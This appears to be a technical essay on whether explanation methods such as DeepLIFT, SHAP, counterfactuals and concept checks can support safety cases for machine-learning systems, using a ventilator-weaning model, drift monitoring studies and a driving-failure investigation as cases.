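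The second limit also requires a definition of when a patient became ready. Hospital records show when clinicians removed the tube, which may be hours after they could safely have done so. If the training labels come from those times, a network that reproduces the labels perfectly will be late whenever the clinicians were.

#### The scores

The convolutional network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a weighted formula that people can read. A decision tree scored 0.808 and a simpler neural network 0.784. Jia and colleagues chose the convolutional network because they prioritised performance, but they state that logistic regression would be the right choice if interpretability mattered more.

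The AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, but both error rates also depend on the threshold for calling a patient ready. Suppose the scores of ready and unready patients follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set so that the model calls patients ready in 5% of the hours when they are not. The convolutional network would then recognise about 64% of the hours when patients are ready, and logistic regression about 38%, which would be a good reason to prefer the network.

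Even so, a 5% error rate might be far too high. The model makes a prediction every hour, so a patient who stays unready for two days would receive an average of 2.4 false "ready" predictions. The requirement would have to specify how many are acceptable.

#### The influential training cases

Jia and colleagues had to decide whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed, meaning they needed the tube again within 48 hours. These patients may have come off the ventilator too early, and training on them could lead the model to repeat that mistake. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test case on which the two disagreed. The network trained without the failed extubations gave the correct answer, which was to continue ventilation.

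To find out which training cases had misled the other network, they calculated the influence of each training case *z* on the error *L* for the test case:

influence(*z*) = −∇*L*(test case)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The symbol ∇ stands for how the error changes with the network's parameters, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss around the parameters' current values. A positive result means that giving *z* more weight would increase the error on the test case, so *z* is harmful. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were extubation failures.

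Three failures in 15 cases would not be surprising if failures were common in the training data, but Jia and colleagues do not report how common they were. *Predicting Extubation Failure in Intensive Care* (2024) lists an earlier study on MIMIC-III with a failure rate of 17%. At that rate, 15 randomly chosen cases would contain 2.6 failures on average, and three or more 48% of the time. If the rate were 5%, three or more would occur only 4% of the time, and the result would be much more convincing. Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. If one patient can supply several training cases, all three failures might come from the same person.

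The choice of test case weakens the evidence further. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one network is right whenever they disagree. The team report that including the failures changed accuracy only slightly. If the networks disagreed on 40 of 1,000 test cases, for example, and their accuracy differed by 0.4 percentage points, one would be right in 22 of those cases and the other in 18. A single case in which the chosen network was right is therefore weak evidence for choosing it.

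The team also looked at the most influential extubation failures and found that more of them were harmful than helpful. To interpret this, an assessor would need the same comparison for successful extubations. It would also help to know how often each network wrongly calls a patient ready when extubation would fail, because such patients will still come to the hospital whether or not the training data include them.

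#### The ranking of features

DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method, compares the activity of each neuron with its activity on a reference input. Jia and colleagues averaged the DeepLIFT scores over the whole dataset. The highest-ranked features were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. The team compared the ranking with published evidence, including a checklist for taking patients off ventilators, and consulted clinicians. They concluded that the ranking matched clinical expectations.

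An average can hide a dangerous dependence in a small group. If the network relied heavily on age for only 2% of patients, this would barely affect the ranking. And if the average kept the sign of each score, an effect that was positive for half the patients and negative for the rest could cancel out.

The reference input, which used the lowest value of every feature in the dataset, may also have lowered some scores. If the data store gender as 0 or 1, every patient coded 0 matches the reference and gets a gender score of zero, however much the network relies on gender. The team could check this by swapping the recorded gender and measuring how much the prediction changes, separately for men and women.

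The paper does not report a criterion that the team set before seeing the ranking. This matters because clinicians could find a reason for almost any of these features to be important. If they would accept 20 of the 25, the top five in a random ranking would all be acceptable 29% of the time. If they had instead named ten features in advance, the top five in a random ranking would all be among those ten only 0.5% of the time.

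#### The counterfactual explanations

To show that the model is robust, Jia and colleagues took one patient for whom it recommended continued ventilation and searched for altered inputs that would reverse the answer. An output above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. The table shows some of the features in the three examples they found:

| | Patient | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
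| Features changed | – | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Trial of breathing without support | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Set pressure at the end of a breath | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Spontaneous breaths per minute | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Model output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The examples show that changing five features is enough to reverse the prediction. They don't support the team's conclusion that at least five have to change, because fewer changes might also reverse it. The team could almost instantly test all 30 smaller combinations of the changes in each example, but they would need a proof to rule out every other combination. If 20 of the features can vary, there are 6,195 ways to choose one to four of them, and each choice allows many different values.

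Both five-feature examples also describe an unlikely patient, who has completed a trial of unaided breathing but takes no spontaneous breaths. This could happen only if the ventilator took over all the breathing again after the trial.

All three examples include a completed breathing trial. Clinicians run this trial when they already think the patient may be ready, so a model that predicts readiness only after the result is available would add little to what they know. Three examples for one patient do not establish that the model does this, particularly as the trial was not among the five highest-ranked features. But if it does, its predictions may not be timely. The team could test this by changing "completed" to "no result" for patients who passed the trial.

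Robustness can conflict with the requirement. A model that always recommended ventilation would be perfectly robust by this measure, because no change could reverse its answer, but it would never identify a patient who was ready to come off the ventilator. A safety case therefore has to distinguish changes that should not affect the model's answer, such as a small measurement error, from real improvements in the patient that should.

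### Can clinical judgement close the gap?

Jia and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They state that one patient is not enough to show robustness, that the evidence does not justify using the model in a hospital, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. They also note that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods, and they accept other researchers' objection that explanations describe what a model does without showing that it is right to do so.

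They reply that explanations were never meant to close this gap alone. The ranking shows how the network behaves, and clinicians then judge whether that behaviour is medically sound. They prefer rankings to extracted rules for this because clinicians can agree more easily on which factors matter than on exact rules.

This answers the objection well, because somebody has to decide whether a model should rely on sedation, and clinicians are well qualified to do so. But their expertise does not help with the other weaknesses, because a clinician cannot tell from the ranking whether it is faithful, whether it hides a small group of patients, or how common extubation failures were in the training data. Clinicians may also disagree with each other, so the approval of a few is limited evidence.

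The team could test how much this judgement adds by showing clinicians unlabelled rankings from several models, including the weaker neural network and a model deliberately trained on bad data. If the clinicians approved them all, their approval of the chosen network's ranking would provide almost no evidence that the network was safe.

### Explanations among other evidence

Burton divides the evidence for a learned component into four categories. The ventilator examples here are illustrations:

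| Category | Ventilator example |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | How often a "ready" prediction would lead to re-intubation |
| Evaluation of the model's weaknesses | Whether errors are concentrated among heavily sedated patients |
| Measures during operation | A rule that blocks a "ready" prediction when oxygen levels are too low |
| Measures during design | The removal of extubation failures from the training data |

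Explanations belong to the second category, where Burton lists them among "introspective measures". Burton warns that these measures may not directly measure properties that lead to errors, although they can increase confidence in other analyses. One category is usually not enough on its own. For example, direct measurement needs the right mix of test cases, and an explanation may show which cases are missing. If a ranking shows that the network relies heavily on sedation, testers can collect cases in which staff recorded the sedation level wrongly.

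Burton also requires developers to argue that the property they measure clearly correlates with the failures that matter for safety. This is a testable form of the fifth premise. Developers could train 20 versions of the ventilator model and check whether the versions with more consistent explanations also make fewer dangerous errors. Viviano and colleagues ran a similar test on medical images and found no strong relationship.

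Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, use seven types of evidence, which they expect to overlap: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, model-based and operational. In these terms, a ranking that clinicians have approved combines mechanistic and expert-driven evidence. Separating the two is useful because the clinicians could be right about medicine while the ranking is wrong about the network.

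### Turning requirements into checks on concepts

A ranking works reasonably well for hospital records, where each input has a medical meaning. Jia and colleagues consider saliency maps less suitable for images because a highlighted region may not match anything a clinician would name. They suggest measuring the importance of concepts that clinicians define in advance. Several research teams have developed this idea into conditions that software can check.

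Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, propose a language for writing such conditions. One example is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

Whenever the model predicts "truck", its internal representation of the image must match "wheels" more strongly than "ears". To measure the match, the team translated the representation into the one used by CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and compared it with phrases about each concept. They wrote 522 conditions of this kind for an image classifier with ten classes. Software then searched a region of possible internal representations for one that broke a condition. Each search took at most a few seconds because it covered only the last layer of the network.

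The conditions held only in small regions. Three regions without violations had shrunk to a single point, so their proofs covered almost nothing. Some violations elsewhere may be false alarms, because a region can include representations that no real image would produce. The proofs also depend on CLIP and the translation correctly identifying what counts as "wheels".

Even a perfect proof that the classifier represents wheels would not show that it uses them to recognise trucks. It could represent the wheels because they appear in the picture, but recognise trucks by the road underneath them. Such a classifier would satisfy the condition but might fail on a truck parked on grass.

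Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Attack logics, not outputs* with rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". They attached a simple detector for each concept to the network's hidden layers, searched for small image changes that made the network break a rule, and retrained it on the altered images. In one test, they added coloured rectangles to pictures of traffic signs so that a network could identify the sign by the rectangle.

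For one type of network, retraining with the rules raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.132 to 0.939. Retraining on ordinary attacks, which try only to change the final answer, achieved 0.926, so the rules added little. Retraining with the rules also gave less protection against ordinary attacks, with an F1 score of 0.676 compared with 0.885 for retraining on those attacks.

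Dankworth and colleagues warn that complying with the rules does not prove that a network reasons soundly. A network breaks a rule such as "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" only when the first part is true and the second is false. If it never detects an octagon, it complies on every image, even if it identifies all signs by their rectangles. Developers who report compliance should also report how often the first part was true on images of real stop signs.

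Changing a concept inside the model tests more directly whether the model uses it. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) does this in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, weakening one harmful concept at a time in the model's internal representation. Unsafe behaviour fell greatly on tasks related to that concept, such as placing petrol near a stove, while performance on similar but harmless tasks barely changed. The harmless tasks matter because disabling the robot would also have prevented the unsafe behaviour.

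Developers of a lane detector could use the same design. They would weaken the "guardrail" concept and measure lane errors on ordinary roads and on roads where roadworks have moved the lane. If errors fell at the roadworks, the detector had been relying on guardrails in a way that breaks the requirement. If nothing changed, they would have to repeat the test on a detector trained to follow guardrails before concluding that their own does not rely on guardrails.

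## Keeping the links valid after deployment

A safety case concerns one version of a model, with evidence from certain data for a certain requirement. After approval, hospitals retrain their models, roads and patients change, and regulators revise their limits. Each kind of change puts different links in doubt:

| Change | Links in doubt | What developers must redo | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
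| Retrained model | Behaviour to explanation, and therefore explanation to requirement | Tests, explanations, faithfulness checks and the comparison with the criterion | The hazard analysis, the requirement and the criterion |
| Data shift, same model | Examined cases to the operational design domain | Tests and explanations on new cases, and the domain itself if conditions have moved outside it | Explanations of individual old cases |
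| New requirement | Hazard to requirement, and explanation to requirement | The criterion, the comparison with it and any new tests | Faithful explanations of the unchanged model |

### What a change breaks

Jia and colleagues write that developers should regenerate explanations whenever they update a model. In their ventilator case, this would mean replacing nearly all the evidence, because the scores, influential training cases, feature ranking and counterfactual examples all describe particular trained networks. The safety argument also records why the team chose each explanation method. Those reasons could still apply after retraining, but only if the new model is the same type. DeepLIFT works only on neural networks, so it could not explain a replacement built from decision trees.

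Changing the decision threshold can break a link even if the network stays the same. One of the team's counterfactual examples reversed the recommendation because its output, 0.44, was below the threshold of 0.5. If a more cautious hospital lowered the threshold to 0.4, the example would no longer reverse the recommendation. The feature ranking would stay the same because it explains the output, which does not depend on the threshold.

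A new requirement creates a different problem, because it needs a new criterion and the developers have already seen the current model's explanations. They could ask people who have not seen the explanations to write the criterion.

A better overall score after retraining does not show that the new model is safe wherever the old one was. Suppose an update raises the number of correct predictions from 900 to 920 in 1,000 patients. It may have corrected 20 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 70 and made 50 new ones. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) warns that new errors on cases the old model got right can hurt clinicians who have learned to work with that model.

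The paper simulated three model updates on 78,475 emergency department visits, each adding data that only some patients had. When the new data improved prediction, the update changed the ranking of patients without those data more than ordinary retraining did, and moved them down the alert lists. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, did not show this extra re-ranking. Developers should therefore retest the cases the old model got right, and report results separately for patients who lack the new data.

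### Same accuracy, different ranking

Suppose a ventilator model relies on two airway pressures, *a* and *b*, that normally rise and fall together. Retraining changes how it combines them:

old output = 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*

new output = 0.2*a* + 0.8*b*

The two models give the same output whenever *a* equals *b*, so they are equally accurate on ordinary patients. But *b* has replaced *a* at the top of the ranking. If the sensor for *b* reads 3 units too low, the old model's output falls by 0.6 and the new model's by 2.4.

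An assessor may conclude that the old ranking no longer describes the installed model, and that developers must repeat their sensor-fault tests. A fault in the sensor for *a* now does less harm, so the change in ranking does not show that the model has become less safe overall.

Feature rankings often reverse when a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model that uses two strongly correlated features, annual income and debt-to-income ratio. When the model is retrained 20 times on the same data with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

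Developers can check whether new data or chance caused a reversal by retraining the model several times on the old data and seeing how much the feature ranking varies. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares the rankings from 20 repetitions across all 190 pairs, measuring the correlation between the two rankings in each pair and the overlap between their top five features.

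Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models, which gives a stable ranking in which interchangeable inputs tie. This suits a hospital that uses the average prediction of all the models. If the hospital installs only one model, the averaged scores may hide which pressure sensor that model depends on.

A stable ranking of feature importance does not prove that nothing has changed. In *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026), the most important features in an industrial model stayed in nearly the same order after updates, although both the data and the relationship the model had to learn had drifted.

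Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested whether old explanations still describe retrained models that detect fraud in card transactions. A deletion test replaced each explanation's top five features with typical values and measured how much the retrained model's score changed. Replacing the features from the original model's explanations produced 72% to 77% of the change produced by replacing those from fresh explanations. The old explanations still did far better than random features, so they could help with a first diagnosis, but Ozechi recommends regenerating explanations after every update when people need an accurate account of current decisions. The study used only one dataset and one type of detector.

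Ozechi also reports that explanations became less faithful for the unchanged model, because the effect of replacing its top five features fell by 9% over four later periods. But that model had also come to rely on more features, which would make the top five matter less even if every explanation were exactly right.

### What to record

Developers can find out-of-date evidence quickly only if they recorded what it depended on. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, recommends keeping every explanation under version control and linking it to a hash of the model or data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. For the ventilator ranking, a full record might contain:

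| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the network's weights and the decision threshold |
| Data | Hashes of the training records and of the records behind the ranking |
| Explanation settings | Method, software version, reference input, number of samples and random seeds |
| Criterion | Its text, and the date when the developers fixed it |
| Safety-case claim | "The model's predictions have a valid clinical basis" |

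The record should include the random seeds because many versions of SHAP estimate their scores from random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs on the same model, input and prediction can disagree substantially, even about which feature ranks first. Recording a run's seed lets an assessor reproduce its ranking, but checking whether the ranking depends on the seed requires runs with several seeds.

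Software can then follow the links from a change to the claims it may affect. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) demonstrates this on emergency-response drones. One safety requirement is that a drone flying autonomously must fetch data on restricted airspace. The old design checked for restrictions continuously, but the new one checks only when the drone plans a new path. The software compares the two versions and marks the old design and code as deleted and the new ones as added. It then follows trace links to a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause a hazard, and from there to the safety case. It places warnings on the linked items, including the fault "drone operates on stale restricted-airspace data".

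Both designs fetch the data, so either might pass a simple check that the requirement has code and a successful test. The link to the fault shows why the change could be dangerous. If the authorities close an area for a medical helicopter after the drone has planned its path, the new design may not detect the closure. The proposed tools therefore also prompt developers to record why they made a change and what alternatives they considered, so that a safety analyst can judge whether the reasons are sound.

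Agrawal and Cleland-Huang acknowledge that their approach shows every change and cannot yet separate harmless changes from harmful ones. This is a bigger problem for machine learning, because retraining usually changes nearly every weight and would trigger warnings on every claim about the model. A more useful tool would also rerun the linked tests and explanations, and list first the claims whose criteria the new model fails.

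### A proposal for NHS safety files

England's National Health Service already has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. They require a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which lists hazards with their controls and evidence. Gigiu proposes adding explanations to these existing documents at five checkpoints:

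| Checkpoint | Evidence from explanations | Document it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Feature rankings and checks for bias | Hazard log |
| Validation and verification | Explanations of individual cases, and counterfactuals | Clinical risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Evidence that clinicians can use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | A summary of findings with traces to the safety argument | Clinical safety case |
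| Post-market surveillance | Shifts in explanations over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

Gigiu illustrates the proposal with a simulated warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A SHAP ranking shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The safety team logs the hazard that the model may miss unusual cases. After the developers add data and retrain the model, a new ranking looks more balanced, and they add it to the safety case. This links the hazard to the retraining, but a more balanced ranking does not show that the new model misses fewer unusual cases. The team would need to test it on patients with unusual cases.

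Gigiu states that the framework has not been tried in a working hospital. It is also unclear how much a safety case should rely on explanations. Gigiu calls them "core safety evidence rather than supplementary material" but also "corroborative rather than conclusive". These descriptions are compatible if every safety case must include explanations and none may rest on them alone. However, a hospital would still need to know what to do if a model's explanations shifted while its accuracy held steady. Gigiu asks hospitals to define thresholds for such shifts but proposes no values.

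The proposal contains an out-of-date trace link. It cites Articles 61 and 62 of the EU AI Act for monitoring after sale, but those numbers come from the original draft. The final Act covers monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents in Articles 72 and 73.

### Do explanations warn of failure earlier?

Monitoring explanations is attractive because it does not require the right answers, which may arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier whose precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors that lacked the right answers did not reliably detect the drop. A monitor that tracked precision raised an alarm soon after the decline began if the answers arrived instantly, but never raised one during the simulation if they took a year. For the ventilator model, clinicians know within 48 hours whether a patient has needed the tube again, but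 they may never know whether a patient who stayed on the ventilator could have come off it sooner.

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) define explanation shift as the statistical distance between a model's explanations on its original data and on new data. Their detector is a second model that classifies explanations as old or new. If it does no better than guessing, there is no sign of a shift. An earlier paper by the team, *Explanation Shift* (2022), proposed such shifts as an indicator of declining performance, but the 2023 paper states that the method does not overcome known limits on predicting that decline.

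In one example, a model correctly adds two inputs, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. When the inputs later swap ranges, the explanations change completely, but the model is still right. Explanations can also stay the same while predictions become wrong. If a new treatment changes what happens to patients with the same measurements, an unchanged model's explanations won't reflect this, because they depend only on the model and its inputs.

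Evidence from a hospital in Southampton suggests that changes in a model's explanations might give early warning of declining performance. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained a model on emergency attendances to predict who would need admission. When COVID-19 arrived, its AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.826. In March 2020 the SHAP importance of breathing rate and mode of arrival rose before the weekly AUC clearly declined. But the number and mix of patients had also visibly changed by then, so a much simpler monitor could have raised the alarm. The importance of breathing rate had also risen in December 2019, perhaps because of flu, while performance stayed stable, so an alarm based on it might have sounded then too. Duckworth and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold in advance, so the study cannot show how much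 warning the explanations would have given.

*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) measures the warning time directly. Its models classify graphs (networks of linked points) and can often recognise a case from either of two patterns. Similarly, a lane detector might accept either paint or a guardrail. As the paint wears away, the detector's explanations would shift towards the guardrail while its answers were still right. Errors would begin only when the guardrail disappeared as well.

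The models output sets of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The table shows how early the explanation monitor raised an alarm, measured in steps before this rate collapsed. Each simulation had 130 steps, with 60 steps of drift, and the researchers simulated each type of change 30 times.

| Change to the data | Median warning |
|---|---|
| Links in one pattern gradually thin out | 14.5 steps |
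| Its points gradually disappear | 13 steps |
| Its links gradually move through new points | 8.5 steps |
| Its points disappear while harmless new links appear | 8 steps |
| Both patterns collapse at once | None |

These warnings come earlier than those from performance monitoring, even when that monitoring gets answers instantly. However, the original monitor reacted 14 steps too late when links moved through new points, and Szandala and Raczkowski added a second measure after seeing this. A warning also depends on the model having a good enough fallback. Of 30 trained models, 12 fell short of a threshold set in advance, and their median alarm came 3.5 steps after the failure.

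Explanations also gave no clear advantage over monitoring the inputs. With thresholds chosen to avoid false alarms, a monitor that only tracked how many links each point had gave a median warning of 8 steps, compared with 3 for the main explanation measure. It also detected a change in background links that made the models fail in all 30 runs. The main explanation measure missed this change every time.

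The researchers then added gradual drift to real data on Bitcoin transactions. The explanation monitor gave a median warning of 27 steps, with no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. Monitors of the inputs warned slightly earlier but gave two or three false alarms. Fifteen runs are too few to show which is more reliable, because a monitor that raises false alarms in 18% of runs would still have a 5% chance of raising none in 15. When a real event, the shutdown of a dark-web market, made the models fail suddenly, no monitor that worked without the correct answers gave a warning.

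Explanation shift can therefore provide earlier warning of gradual, artificial drift in models with a fallback, but the study did not test naturally occurring gradual harm. Hospitals and carmakers have good reason to run several monitors together, as *FMMO* (2026) proposes for explanation stability and estimated performance. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) offers another option, which detects harmful changes from disagreement between predictive models and needs neither explanations nor the right answers. The team tested it on a large hospital dataset.

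### Investigating a driving failure

If monitoring fails to prevent an accident, investigators have to trace the behaviour to its cause. A case from Priyadershi and colleagues' driving experiments shows how little current explanations may help. As a car slowly approached a stop signal, the model planned a path from camera images whose brightness the researchers had altered. This path deviated by 32.37 m from the one it planned with clean images. If this figure combines 64 points along the path, as in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's tests with fog and noise, the typical distance between the paths was about 4 m.

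An investigator who looked for the cause in the explanations would have found the following:

- **SHAP** ranked brightness eighth. Four of its top five features described the shape of the path, which is part of what the investigator needs to explain.
- **The causal model** had access to a label that identified the brightness change. But the anomaly it found from the data was further down the chain, so it pointed to a symptom.
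- **The written reasoning** stayed the same. This is not independent evidence against it, because the researchers selected the case from "silent failures", which they defined as failures where the reasoning did not change.

The results across the whole dataset were also poor. SHAP placed the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of comparable silent failures. When the researchers tried to identify the disturbance from its later effects alone, they were right 30.4% of the time, no better than the 30.8% they would have scored by always naming the most common answer. The rubric's preference for causal models in incident investigation therefore does not mean that an investigator can rely on the cause such a model names.

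After a real crash, nobody would have a label stating that brightness was the problem. The comparison of clean and disturbed clips, which did detect all seven disturbances, suggests a better approach: record enough to run the model again, then change one condition at a time. EASA's objective on recording data for use after an operation points the same way. For a car, the logs would need to include:

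| Log | What it lets investigators do |
|---|---|
| Original camera frames and the car's recent motion, with exact times | Give the model the same inputs |
| Exposure settings and camera faults | Distinguish a bright scene from a badly adjusted camera |
| Model and software versions, settings and random seed | Reproduce the calculation |
| Planned path, written reasoning and alarms | Confirm that the replay matches what happened |
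| Steering and braking commands, actual movement and the driver's actions | Check whether the plan caused the car's movement |

The camera frames take up the most space. Thirty seconds of uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second needs about 5.6 GB per camera. A car could keep overwriting the last 30 seconds and save them permanently only after a crash, hard braking or a driver's intervention. Compression would save space but could alter the details that misled the model.

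Investigators would first replay the original frames to confirm that the model produces the recorded path, then correct the brightness and see whether the path returns to normal. They should also try other changes, such as removing a shadow or a vehicle, because a path that responds to brightness may also respond to something else. If glare has turned part of the image completely white, no correction can recover what was there, and investigators would need a second camera with a different exposure or frames from before the glare.

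If correcting the brightness restores the path, developers have evidence of a new triggering condition. They can add it to the hazard analysis, set a limit on the path error it may cause, and search recordings from other cars for similar scenes. They can then follow the trace links to every claim that relied on tests without such scenes.
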